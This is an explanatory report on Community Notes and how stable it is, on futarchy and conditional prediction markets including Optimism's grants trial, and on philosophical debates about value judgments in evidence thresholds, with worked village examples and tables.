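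Displayed notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another that found posts spread 62% less on average and that their authors were more likely to delete them. But a note can't reach people who saw the post before the note appeared, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of more than 24 hours. AI writers may shorten that delay. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed notes, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

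### How often do opponents agree?

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) examined 2.3 million notes and sorted about a fifth of them into topics by keyword. X had displayed 10.9% of all the notes, but the rate varied widely by topic.

| Topic | Share of notes displayed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
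| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Some of the difference may come from worse notes on political topics rather than from partisan raters. Writers also take sides, and in the same data 71% of notes fell in their author's own camp, compared with 50% by chance. So one side usually writes a correction and the other decides whether to let it through, rather than the two working out the facts together.

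Community Notes raters are divided by more than politics, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second division as one over trust in institutions such as health agencies, official statistics and mainstream news. The standard model places each rater on a single line that roughly matches left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second dimension, the model predicted ratings it had not been trained on about 6% more accurately, while a third dimension added almost nothing. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

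Some of the notes in that last group may have been poor, but the pattern suggests a limit to bridging between parties. A conservative and a progressive may both accept a note about vaccines because they trust the health agency it cites, but the note can still fail because other people on both sides don't trust that agency. Requiring agreement on both dimensions would hide even more notes, while accepting agreement on either one would let through notes that half the raters reject.

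Community Notes often lose the agreement that got them displayed. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 displayed notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other posts, 17% higher for notes on health, and about 31% lower for notes on science.

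Displaying a note seems to trigger some of these reversals. The number of ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared. People who usually rated like the note's author became more favourable, while people who usually rated the opposite way became less so. This second group gave only 8% of the ratings in the hours around display. When the researchers rescored the notes without this second group's post-display ratings, the notes that had disappeared gained the most in quality score.

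The researchers think those late ratings were more likely biased than honest corrections of bad notes, partly because most other raters still approved of the notes and because the opposing group also marked down notes that cited reliable sources. They can't tell from their data whether the ratings came from personal bias or an organised campaign.

Some people organize campaigns against notes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note refuting a post by the account Shadow of Ezra, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin injections. The note gained helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its 160,000 or more Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status.

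A campaign may not need many people, because a few already do most of the rating. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters had given about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were also the most partisan. They then removed the ten most active people, out of more than a million, and reran X's scoring software. Without those ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) no longer qualified.

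### "Helpful" does not mean "true"

Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, so a single rating combines their judgments of whether it is accurate, relevant and fairly worded. Accuracy clearly affects these ratings. For example, Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which notes with a link to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of being rated helpful. But a low rating doesn't show whether the rater thought the note was false or thought it was true but irrelevant.

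This matters most for notes that add missing context. A post might say that crime in a city fell by 10% last year, and a note might add that crime is still higher than it was five years ago. Both can be true, but whether readers need the note depends on which comparison matters for judging the city's government. The two camps are likely to disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with crime statistics. How much evidence a note should have before X displays it is also partly a value judgment.

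X could partly separate disagreements about accuracy from disagreements about relevance by asking raters whether a note is accurate and, separately, whether readers of the post need it. If both camps called a note accurate but only one thought it necessary, the disagreement would be about relevance. Raters might still call a note inaccurate to keep it from being shown, just as some respondents in the fact-or-opinion surveys gave insincere answers to make a point. But X would at least have a record of which question people disagreed about.

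The example with two camps shows the opposite problem, in which a true note fails because one side dislikes it. Defenders of the system reply that it is meant to earn trust across parties. X promises to show a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful, which is a promise about agreement rather than truth. A correction that only one side believes may do little for the people the post has misled. Kahan's experiments support this, since people trusted an expert less when his conclusion went against their own group's usual view. Nudo and colleagues also cite research finding that people across the political spectrum generally trusted community notes more than labels from professional fact-checkers.

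This is a strong argument for being careful about what to display, but a weaker one for displaying nothing, because the absence of a note can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings look more accurate. A reader of X who sees no note can't tell whether nobody checked the post, raters rejected the correction, or the two camps failed to agree.

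A group that has to make a decision needs to know whether people from both camps accepted a claim after looking at the sources. If they did, the group can probably use it. If they split, the claim may still be true, and someone has to investigate further. Chuai and colleagues suggest that expert fact-checkers take the lead on high-stakes or politically charged posts. This would leave the crowd with the questions it handles well, but experts would be settling the facts that people are least willing to accept from experts.

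### Meta's version

On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that it "does not decide what gets rated or written – the community does". The company has since begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. If it fully launches them there, it plans to phase out its fact-checking programme in those countries too.

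Replacing professional fact-checkers with volunteers may weaken the volunteers' notes. Nudo and colleagues point out that contributors on X often rely on professional fact-checks when they write notes. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, volunteers may have less to cite.

In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board, which it created to review its content decisions, how to decide which countries to leave out of the expansion of Community Notes. In its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta asked the Board to focus on conditions in each country rather than on the product's design or algorithm. But whether notes suit a country depends partly on how the algorithm handles that country's divisions. An algorithm that represents disagreement along a single line might work badly where the main divide is ethnic or regional and cuts across party politics.

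The Oversight Board replied with conditions to consider, including how repressive a country is. It said such programmes have done best where civil society is strong. Ideally, it said, contributors should have independent media to cite and be able to take part without fear. The Board called its recommendations "necessarily conditional", because nobody could answer Meta's questions conclusively without enough testing and detailed data on how the algorithm works in practice. It asked Meta to keep collecting and reporting such data.

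## Can betting markets settle the facts once voters have set the goal?

Betting markets can turn a goal into a recommendation on each policy. But they can't correct a badly defined goal, and a policy's price can be high for reasons that have little to do with its likely effects. In Robin Hanson's futarchy, people bet on what a policy would do, and those who forecast badly lose money to those who forecast well. Unlike Community Notes, this doesn't require opponents to agree.

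### How futarchy would work

Countries often adopt policies that informed people already know to be bad. Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, blames this largely on democracy's failure to gather information. Voters gain little by studying policy, and governments often use experts to justify decisions they have already made. In a betting market, anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. Hanson cites research in which betting markets were closer to the results of US presidential elections than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets also beat the official forecasts of Hewlett-Packard's printer sales six times out of eight. But those traders were predicting elections and sales, not choosing policies, and Hanson knew of no study that compared markets with academic-style institutions.

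His slogan for the new system is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". It would work like this:

1. Elected representatives define a goal measure, and an agency calculates it after the fact.
2. Someone proposes a policy, perhaps for a fee.
3. Two conditional markets open. In one, people bet on what the goal measure will be if the policy passes. In the other, they bet on what it will be if the policy fails.
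4. If the first market's estimate is clearly higher, the policy becomes law.
5. The operator cancels all the bets in the market whose condition did not come true. The other bets pay out once the agency publishes the measure.

The design also needs a rule for what counts as "clearly." One rule Hanson suggests is that, in each of two consecutive weeks, the gap between the two prices must average at least twice the usual gap between offers to buy and offers to sell. The design doesn't require traders to be human, so AI systems could bet too.

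Suppose the village with the flood problem tries this. Residents vote for a "village score" from 0 to 100 that combines household income, flood damage and a survey of how much people enjoy the riverside. The clerk will calculate the score in five years, and each contract will then pay $1 per point. By the deadline, contracts cost $62 in the "build" market and $57 in the "don't build" market. The council had agreed to build the barrier if the "build" price was at least $3 higher, so it goes ahead.

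Here is what would happen to four people who traded along the way:

| Trader | Trade | Council builds, score is 65 | Council doesn't build, score is 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Buys a "build" contract from Ben for $60 | Receives $65 and gains $5 | Gets her $60 back |
| Ben | Sells Ana that contract | Keeps $60, pays $65 and loses $5 | Returns the $60 |
| Carla | Buys a "don't build" contract from Dev for $57 | Gets her $57 back | Receives $55 and loses $2 |
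| Dev | Sells Carla that contract | Returns the $57 | Keeps $57, pays $55 and gains $2 |

Ana bought because she thought the score would be about 66 with a barrier, and Ben sold because he expected about 56. Each purchase raises the price a little and each sale lowers it, so the final price reflects what traders were willing to bet money on.

The "build" price of $62 was fairly accurate, since the actual score was 65. Nobody will ever learn whether $57 was a good estimate, because the village didn't go those five years without a barrier. Every decision in a futarchy depends on two forecasts, and only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested.

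In the decision formula, the goal measure supplies the values *V(o)*, and each price estimates the whole sum for one option. A price of $62 doesn't show how many floods the traders expect, so if the residents later decide that the riverside should count double, they will need new markets. In the Denver method, by contrast, the ballistics experts rated each bullet on each dimension, so anyone could change the weights and redo the sum.

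### What the goal measure has to settle

Hanson, in *Futarchy*, describes the system as ideologically neutral. It could lead to extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what traders think would achieve it. That leaves a lot for the goal measure to decide. Hanson's simplest national version starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year:

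$$W = \sum_{t} \frac{\sqrt{\text{GDP}_t}}{(1+r)^t}$$

*t* is the number of years from now, and *r* is a discount rate of a few percent that gives later years less weight. Even this short formula contains several value judgments.

The discount rate determines how much future gains count. At 3%, a gain fifty years from now counts for 23% as much as the same gain today, and at 1% it counts for 61%. A policy with large costs now and large benefits for people not yet born could pass at 1% and fail at 3%, even if every trader made the same forecast.

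Scoring policies by the square root of GDP makes a country averse to risk. A policy with an even chance of bringing GDP to 64 or 144 units scores the same as one that guarantees 100, because the square roots of 64 and 144 are 8 and 12, which average 10, the square root of 100. A country that used plain GDP would prefer the gamble, which averages 104.

The representatives also have to decide whose welfare counts. Hanson suggests that a country could take the square root for each group of citizens separately and add up the results. This would reward equality, since two groups with 50 each score 14.1, while groups with 90 and 10 score 12.6. Representatives could also give some groups more weight than others, or include foreigners and animals. Hanson's example gives a weight of 10% to any person anywhere and 50% to allies, possible children and likely migrants. He thinks population changes may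 be among the hardest to handle.

Representatives would also choose what to add to GDP, such as lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness, and how much each should count. Some of these are hard to measure. To measure the beauty of city centres, Hanson proposes having several independent commissions rank cities around the world and using the median ranking, so traders would be forecasting the commissioners' taste.

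Rights are the hardest part to fit into the formula. Hanson offers two ways to protect them. The measure could give violations a large negative weight, though a policy with large enough benefits could still violate a right. Alternatively, the constitution could let courts reject policies that violate certain rights, which would remove some questions from the market. Hanson allows the measure to count actions as good or bad in themselves, so a village resident who thinks the council has no right to take private land could ask for either protection.

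Hanson's *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* compares several ways to arrive at the formula. His cautious choice is a legislature that votes on amendments to an existing measure. A more radical one is to let people buy and sell citizenships, then add the market value of all citizenships to that of the country's land and other assets. That would give most weight to the wishes of people who can afford citizenship. Another is to ask randomly chosen citizens which of two packages of outcomes they prefer and fit a formula to their answers, much as Hammond's school inferred people's weights from their judgments of cases.

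The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed that citizens rate their own past year from 0 to 1 and that the government maximise the total. In *Merkle's Futarchy*, Hanson replies that a citizen who wants to influence the total should almost always report exactly 0 or 1, which turns the rating into a vote on whether life has been good or bad. He is more comfortable with measures tied to an organisation's purpose, such as a conference's attendance, or how many people a charity helps and by how much. These are easier to agree on because the organisation's purpose already settles most of the value question.

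### Do values and beliefs separate that easily?

The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy's future, because he doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. Voters' factual beliefs might shape the goal itself, and the market can't correct any mistakes among them. In the village score, for example, some residents may want income to count heavily because they believe that richer people are happier. That belief is a factual claim, but traders have no reason to correct it, since the contracts pay out on income whether or not income makes anyone happy.

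People may also learn what they want only when they see a specific proposal. Someone who votes to make enjoyment of the riverside part of the goal might be horrified when the markets favour demolishing a row of cottages that block the view.

Hanson has answered such objections several times. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he argues that a group has to collapse all its values into one scale if it wants its actions to be consistent, whatever system of government it uses. He replies to the complaint that people would game the measure by saying that politicians already game votes, and that every system has some measure that decides who wins. He also never promised to improve how people choose values. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he wanted to change how governments gather information but "leave the value part alone".

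The argument from consistency shows that a consistent group acts as if it had a single scale, but not that representatives can write that scale down before they see the choices. The comparison with votes is fair, but voters can punish a politician for a harm that nobody defined in advance, while traders earn money from the formula exactly as written. Hanson acknowledges in his original paper that traders would approve policies that widen the gap between measured and real welfare as readily as policies that raise real welfare. He points out that businesses face the same problem when they set targets for managers and salespeople, and often cope.

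His original paper also has an answer to the cottage problem. Before a policy became law, another market would estimate its effect on welfare as the government will define it later, perhaps in a year. If that market clearly predicted harm, the policy would not pass. A trader who noticed that the formula ignored the cottages could bet that representatives would soon fix it. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives up some of the separation between voting on values and betting on beliefs, because these traders would be forecasting what other people will come to value.

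### Does a price show what a policy causes?

A second objection, to the factual half of the system, is that a conditional market estimates what the goal measure will be in the cases where a policy passes. That estimate may not show what difference the policy would make, which is what a council wants to know.

Suppose the village council has a confidential engineers' report and will build the barrier only if the report shows that the river is dangerous. If the river is dangerous, the village score would be 50 with a barrier and 40 without one. If the river is calm, the score would be 70 without a barrier. Traders haven't seen the report but know the council's rule, so they price "build" at $50 and "don't build" at $70. The barrier seems to lower the village's score by 20 points, although it would raise it by 10 in the only case where the council would build it.

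Hanson's original paper illustrates this problem with a company's board that knows more about its chief executive than the traders do. He suggests either letting the insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, or letting the prices determine the decision. He already preferred the second remedy because, as he writes in an essay for the Cato Institute, he expects voters would pay too little attention to markets that only gave advice.

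In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that putting the market in control doesn't solve the problem. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes how Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. The day before closing, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

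Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, so its contracts ought to cost more. But consider someone who pays 90 cents for a coin B contract before the reveal:

| What the organiser reveals | Chance | Coin flipped | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin B is always heads | 59% | B | Receives $1 and gains 10 cents |
| Coin B is always tails | 41% | A | Gets the 90 cents back |

The buyer can't lose if the other traders react sensibly to the news. This holds at any price below $1, so traders should bid the price of coin B far above 60 cents, and in the experiment they did.

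By the time the markets closed, everyone knew what coin B was and the prices were right. But Dynomight described a variation in which they could stay wrong to the end. Each day there is a one in 30 chance that the markets close immediately, and a one in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. The markets are therefore as likely to close before the reveal as after it. If *U* is the price at which a buyer of coin B breaks even, then

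$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 - U) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.59 \times (1 - U) = 0$$

The first term covers the case where the markets close before the reveal and the organiser flips coin B because it costs more. The second covers the case where the reveal comes first and the buyer either wins or gets a refund. Solving for the price gives about 74 cents, so if the markets close before the reveal, the organiser flips coin B even though it is the worse coin.

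The error can be much larger than one percentage point. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the always-heads kind, the same calculation would give it a price of 62 cents, still above coin A. A policy can resemble coin B when people expect to learn more about it before the decision. Refunds protect traders from bad news, so an uncertain policy can look better than a safe one that would do more good on average.

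Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin examples are misleading. He says he has known about the problem since 1999, and that it arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. To avoid this, he recommends letting people with inside information trade, announcing the timing of the decision just beforehand, and deciding before any more information comes out. If nobody knows when the best moment will be, he suggests running a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. In the coin example, traders would then choose between A, B and waiting for the reveal.

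This advice would help, but it conflicts with another part of his design. His example of a "clear" result uses prices averaged over two weeks, so that a brief price swing can't decide a law. New information can arrive during those two weeks, and traders who bet early will factor the chance of a refund into their bets. A shorter window leaves less time for news but makes accidents more likely and manipulation easier.

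Hanson and Dynomight both mention a different remedy, which is to make some decisions at random. In one version, a government follows the prices on 95 of every 100 proposals and refunds the bets on them. It decides the other five by coin toss, and only the bets on those five count. A coin toss doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so those bets pay out according to what the policy does, and a contract on the trick coin is worth 59 cents again.

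This removes the bias, but a few times in every hundred, the government may adopt a policy that the traders expect to do harm, or reject one that they expect to do good. Traders also have less reason to do research when they will probably get their money back. Random decisions could suit an organisation that makes many small grants, but few villages would decide at random whether to build a flood barrier.

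### Optimism's grants trial

Futarchy has been tested mainly in blockchain organisations. A blockchain is a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. Many blockchain projects belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote on proposals much as shareholders do. Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, suggested that DAOs would let people try new forms of governance quickly.

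In 2025, Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, compared futarchy with an ordinary committee. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that a market and the organisation's Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would receive one grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's digital token. Success was measured by how much "total value locked" (the dollar value of the assets people had deposited with a project) increased on the Superchain over 84 days.

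After Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters remained, and they made 5,898 trades with play money. Almost 89% of the forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance before. The table shows the top five on each side, with the market's predicted increase and the council's score.

| Rank | Market | Grants Council |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool ($59 million) | Extra Finance (34) |
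| 2 | SuperForm ($48 million) | Rocket Pool (27) |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets ($47 million) | SuperForm (26) |
| 4 | Avantis ($44 million) | Gyroscope (19) |
| 5 | Polynomial ($41.2 million) | Reservoir (17) |

Deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. The two lists shared two projects, so the comparison depended on the other three in each. Balancer & Beets accounted for most of the difference. The council had ranked it sixth, one point short of the top five, so one more point could have changed the result.

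The market's picks included the two projects that grew most and the one that did worst of all those chosen, while the council's picks were more consistently average. We would expect this pattern from the coin example if refunds make uncertain options attractive. But play money might have had the same effect, because forecasters had nothing real to lose. There were too few projects to tell which explanation is right.

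The forecasts were much too high. Traders expected the five winning projects to grow by about $239 million in total, but one commenter put the actual growth at about $31 million. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated guesses, and that some people bet to win grants for the projects they favoured. A market can still pick good projects if it overestimates all of them equally, since only the ranking matters. But traders in Hanson's scheme lose money when they are wrong, and these traders didn't, so the trial is a weak test of whether having money at stake makes people forecast carefully.

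Another problem was that forecasters estimated only how much each project would grow if it received a grant, and the projects with the highest estimates won. Hanson's rule estimates the outcome both with and without a policy and compares the two. Suppose one project would grow by $50 million with a grant and $49 million without, while another would grow by $20 million with a grant and not at all without. Optimism's ranking would favour the first, although the grant would add only $1 million to its growth and $20 million to the second's.

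Optimism's follow-up, the *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, compared projects just above and below the cutoff for the market's grants, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how each project had been growing beforehand. The analysis covered only 22 projects, so it could have missed a real effect. The market may have been good at identifying projects that were already growing.

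Members of the council also objected to the comparison. One wrote in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that the trial had made the council act as traders without seeing how projects planned to use the money, which is what they normally judge. In a reply to the findings, Optimism said the council had been free to run its usual application process.

### What counted as success

Rocket Pool was the market's first choice and the council's second, but its deposits on the Superchain stayed at $0. Optimism thinks the definition of deposits confused people. Rocket Pool was trying to get more of its token, rETH, onto the Superchain, but the measure counted only deposits in Rocket Pool's own software, so rETH deposited with other projects didn't raise its score. A critic of the trial added that two of the council's choices apparently couldn't have raised their scores under these rules.

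By the official measure, Rocket Pool achieved nothing. If the organisers had counted rETH anywhere on the Superchain, it might have scored well for exactly the same activity. A forecaster could therefore be right about Rocket Pool's plans and still lose a bet on it by misreading what Optimism was counting.

The best-known success also depended on how success was defined. The Grants Council member complained that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when counted in the digital currency ether, and that most of the growth in dollars came from rising prices. Suppose a project holds 100 coins worth $20 each, or $2,000 in total. If people withdraw 10 coins and the price rises to $30, the project has $2,700, which is 35% more in dollars even though it holds 10% fewer coins. Both figures are accurate, and choosing between them means deciding whether the organisation wants more valuable deposits or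 more use of its network. The council member also wrote that Beets had received a low score because it planned to use its grant inefficiently, which the measure did not include.

Clearer wording would have prevented the confusion over Rocket Pool, and Optimism recommended it for future trials. Choosing between dollars and ether takes more than clearer wording, because it is a choice about what the organisation is for. Even careful definitions can leave disputes about how to settle a bet.

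### Current use and the case for reviewers

Futarchy remains a small experiment. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026 by the investment firm Galaxy, reports that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each. Investors are looking for alternatives to members' votes. Ali Yahya of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that DAOs had spent ten years relearning that "direct democracy is a bad idea" (quoted in Weiss, 2026, *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*).

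Asset futarchy, a design for DAOs, uses the price of the organisation's own token as the goal measure. The price is easy to read and hard to dispute, and it suits members who mainly want their investment to grow. But this design skips most of the "vote on values" half of the slogan. Members who care about the project's users or its independence have to hope that the token's price reflects those things.

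People also have a reason to influence markets that control a treasury. Hanson argues that manipulators can't bias prices on average, because other traders profit by betting against them, and he cites laboratory experiments and field evidence. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, replies that someone who would profit from a proposal may find it worthwhile to lose money on the bets. If the proposal fails, the refund rule returns the stake, so trying costs little. The post also warns about proposals too vague for sceptics to bet against with confidence, and about people who threaten to harm the organisation if it turns them down. Even a price that accurately reflects such a threat can reward the person who made it.

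The post concludes that these markets need trusted reviewers who can reject proposals before trading starts. Reviewers would have to decide whether a proposal discloses enough, whether its terms are abusive and whether a warning is really a threat. Whether terms are abusive is partly a question of fact and partly one of values, so reviewers would decide some of the values meant for voters and some of the facts meant for traders. They could also approve their own proposals and block their rivals'. The author knows of no other defence against all of the problems but would welcome one.

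Hanson's original design leaves some decisions to courts instead of traders. Courts would strike down policies that violate constitutional rights or distort how the government measures welfare. They would also judge whether a goal measure has a specific policy built into it, such as a huge bonus for building a particular road, and reject it if so.

One reader of the forum post thought the danger was mostly theoretical. The reader argued that if an organisation approves one proposal that drains its funds, traders will expect more such proposals and mark down its token by much more than the sum at stake, which should make the proposal fail. In the reader's example, a developer asked an organisation to hire him at an above-market rate when it had no vacancy. Hiring him might have cost 1% or 2% of the organisation's value, but the reader would have sold its tokens at a 5% to 10% discount if the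 proposal had passed. The author answered that approval might only reveal that the organisation was already easy to exploit. The lower price would then reflect what traders had learned about the organisation, not harm from the hiring.

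## Where do value judgments enter answers that look factual?

Value judgments enter answers that look factual when someone decides how much evidence is enough, what the words in the question mean and which facts to mention. Answers from experts, raters or traders can contain these judgments even when a group asks them only factual questions. An AI tool makes the same decisions when it says whether a claim is true, and its users usually see only the result.

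### How much evidence is enough?

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do their job without making value judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that the usual arguments for this view were weak. Scientists do have biases and do choose which problems to study, but an opponent can reply that bias is a failing and that choosing a problem happens before the science starts. His own argument concerns a step that no scientist can skip:

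1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. Judging how serious a mistake would be is a value judgment.

A scientist should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, which is an example of the problem of inductive risk.

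Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from weighing each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *C<sub>A</sub>* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *C<sub>R</sub>* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C<sub>A</sub>*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *C<sub>R</sub>*. Accepting is better when

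$$(1-p)\,C_A < p\,C_R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_R}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. Suppose forecasters in the village with the flood problem say there is a 60% chance that the river will flood the high street tonight. A shopkeeper must decide whether to carry her stock upstairs, and a nursing home manager must decide whether to move frail residents to another town. The costs are invented.

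| | Cost of acting on a false alarm | Cost of ignoring a real flood | Threshold | Verdict at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 1 (a tiring evening) | 9 (ruined stock) | 0.1 | Accept |
| Nursing home manager | 9 (a dangerous journey for nothing) | 1 (a night on the upper floor) | 0.9 | Reject |

They agree about the river, and both think a flood is more likely than not, but they reach opposite verdicts. The manager "rejects" the claim only in the sense that she won't act on it. An AI tool that told them both "yes, expect a flood" would have applied somebody's threshold for acting, and that threshold would have been wrong for the nursing home.

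Group tools already use thresholds like this, such as the quality score of 0.4 that a Community Note needs to be shown. That score isn't a probability, but lowering the cutoff would still let through more bad notes, and raising it would hide more good ones.

### Could experts just report the probability?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted that choosing a threshold for evidence requires values and concluded that scientists shouldn't choose one. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough to inject a pet monkey but not a child. The claim "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive it, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the claim once and for all will fail either the child's doctor or the monkey's vet. Using the strictest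 threshold for everyone doesn't help, because it would be too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide.

In the village, an answer of "60%" is more useful than "yes" to both the shopkeeper and the manager, and it lets each of them apply their own priorities.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%, and has had to decide that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, where physics textbooks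 list the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

Rudner's reply is correct but often matters little in practice. An error in a probability changes a decision only if it moves the probability across someone's threshold. The shopkeeper should move her stock if the probability is above 10%, and the manager should stay put if it is below 90%, so neither needs to know whether it is 55% or 65%, though someone with a threshold of 58% would.

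The philosopher of science Heather Douglas raises a broader objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists face inductive risk long before they state a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from research on cancer and dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Suppose a pathologist can't tell whether a growth on a slide of a rat's liver is a tumour. Counting it makes dioxins look more dangerous, which could lead to needless regulation, while leaving it out could expose the public to harm. Researchers must also choose how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. One model assumes that a small enough dose is harmless, and another that every dose adds some risk. A probability calculated after these choices depends on them, and a reader who sees only the final number can't remove their effect.

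A language model makes similar choices when it estimates the chance of a flood, such as which forecasts to rely on and whether to treat an old flood as still relevant.

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the older ideal that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. He argued that scientists needn't make the choices Douglas described. They can run both dioxin models and report both results, count the doubtful slides both ways and give a range, or state a finding conditionally, such as "if there is a safe dose, then...". When they know very little, they can say so. Betz's main example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding and recommends a different kind of statement for each, from an admission that a process is poorly understood to a full probability distribution.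 He thought scientists could keep weakening a claim until it was as certain as "coal burns", when the remaining doubt would make no practical difference.

Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, are not convinced that hedging keeps values out. Few useful claims about the climate or a new vaccine are as certain as "coal burns". A forecast hedged enough to be that certain might say only that the average temperature will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, and no government could plan with that. Somebody still has to decide how much certainty to give up for a more useful answer, which is the problem Rudner raised. Ward and Creel still favour hedging in many cases, but for a political reason. They think a government should be able to justify its policies to people with different values, and a hedged claim is less likely to depend on values that some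 of them reject.

Advisers also rarely control the form of their answer. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of how they must report their results. If the village's warning system has only green, amber and red, a forecaster who thinks a flood is 60% likely must choose a colour, and choosing between amber and red means weighing a false alarm against a missed flood.

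None of these philosophers was writing about AI tools, but their positions imply different rules for what such a tool may output.

| Position | Output it would permit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rudner | A verdict, a probability or a range | The tool makes explicit how it weighed the possible errors |
| Jeffrey | A probability | It gives a verdict only for one particular decision, using the costs that apply there |
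| Douglas | A verdict, a probability or a range | Someone has considered the costs of error when choosing the methods and data too |
| Betz | A range or a conditional statement | It gives a single probability or a verdict only if the evidence puts that beyond reasonable doubt |

A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. If different rainfall models put the chance of a flood anywhere from 35% to 80%, the shopkeeper and the manager both know what to do, because the whole range lies between their thresholds. A resident with a threshold of 50% can't decide from the range and needs either a best guess or more research.

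### What counts as a suit?

In 2025, users of Polymarket, a prediction market that uses cryptocurrency, bet about $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. According to the rule reprinted on Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, a page of market data, the answer would be "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The rule required authentic images and named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source, but it didn't define "suit".

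Zelensky had dressed in a military style since Russia's full-scale invasion. In February 2025, a reporter at the White House asked why he wasn't wearing a suit, and he said he would wear a *kostyum* after the war, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*. The Ukrainian word means a suit, but it can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. On 24 June he wore a black jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and several headlines called the outfit a suit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* describes the jacket and trousers as seemingly cut from the same fabric, but less traditional in shape than Western tailoring. Some traders objected that he had no tie and that the outfit wasn't a matching set.

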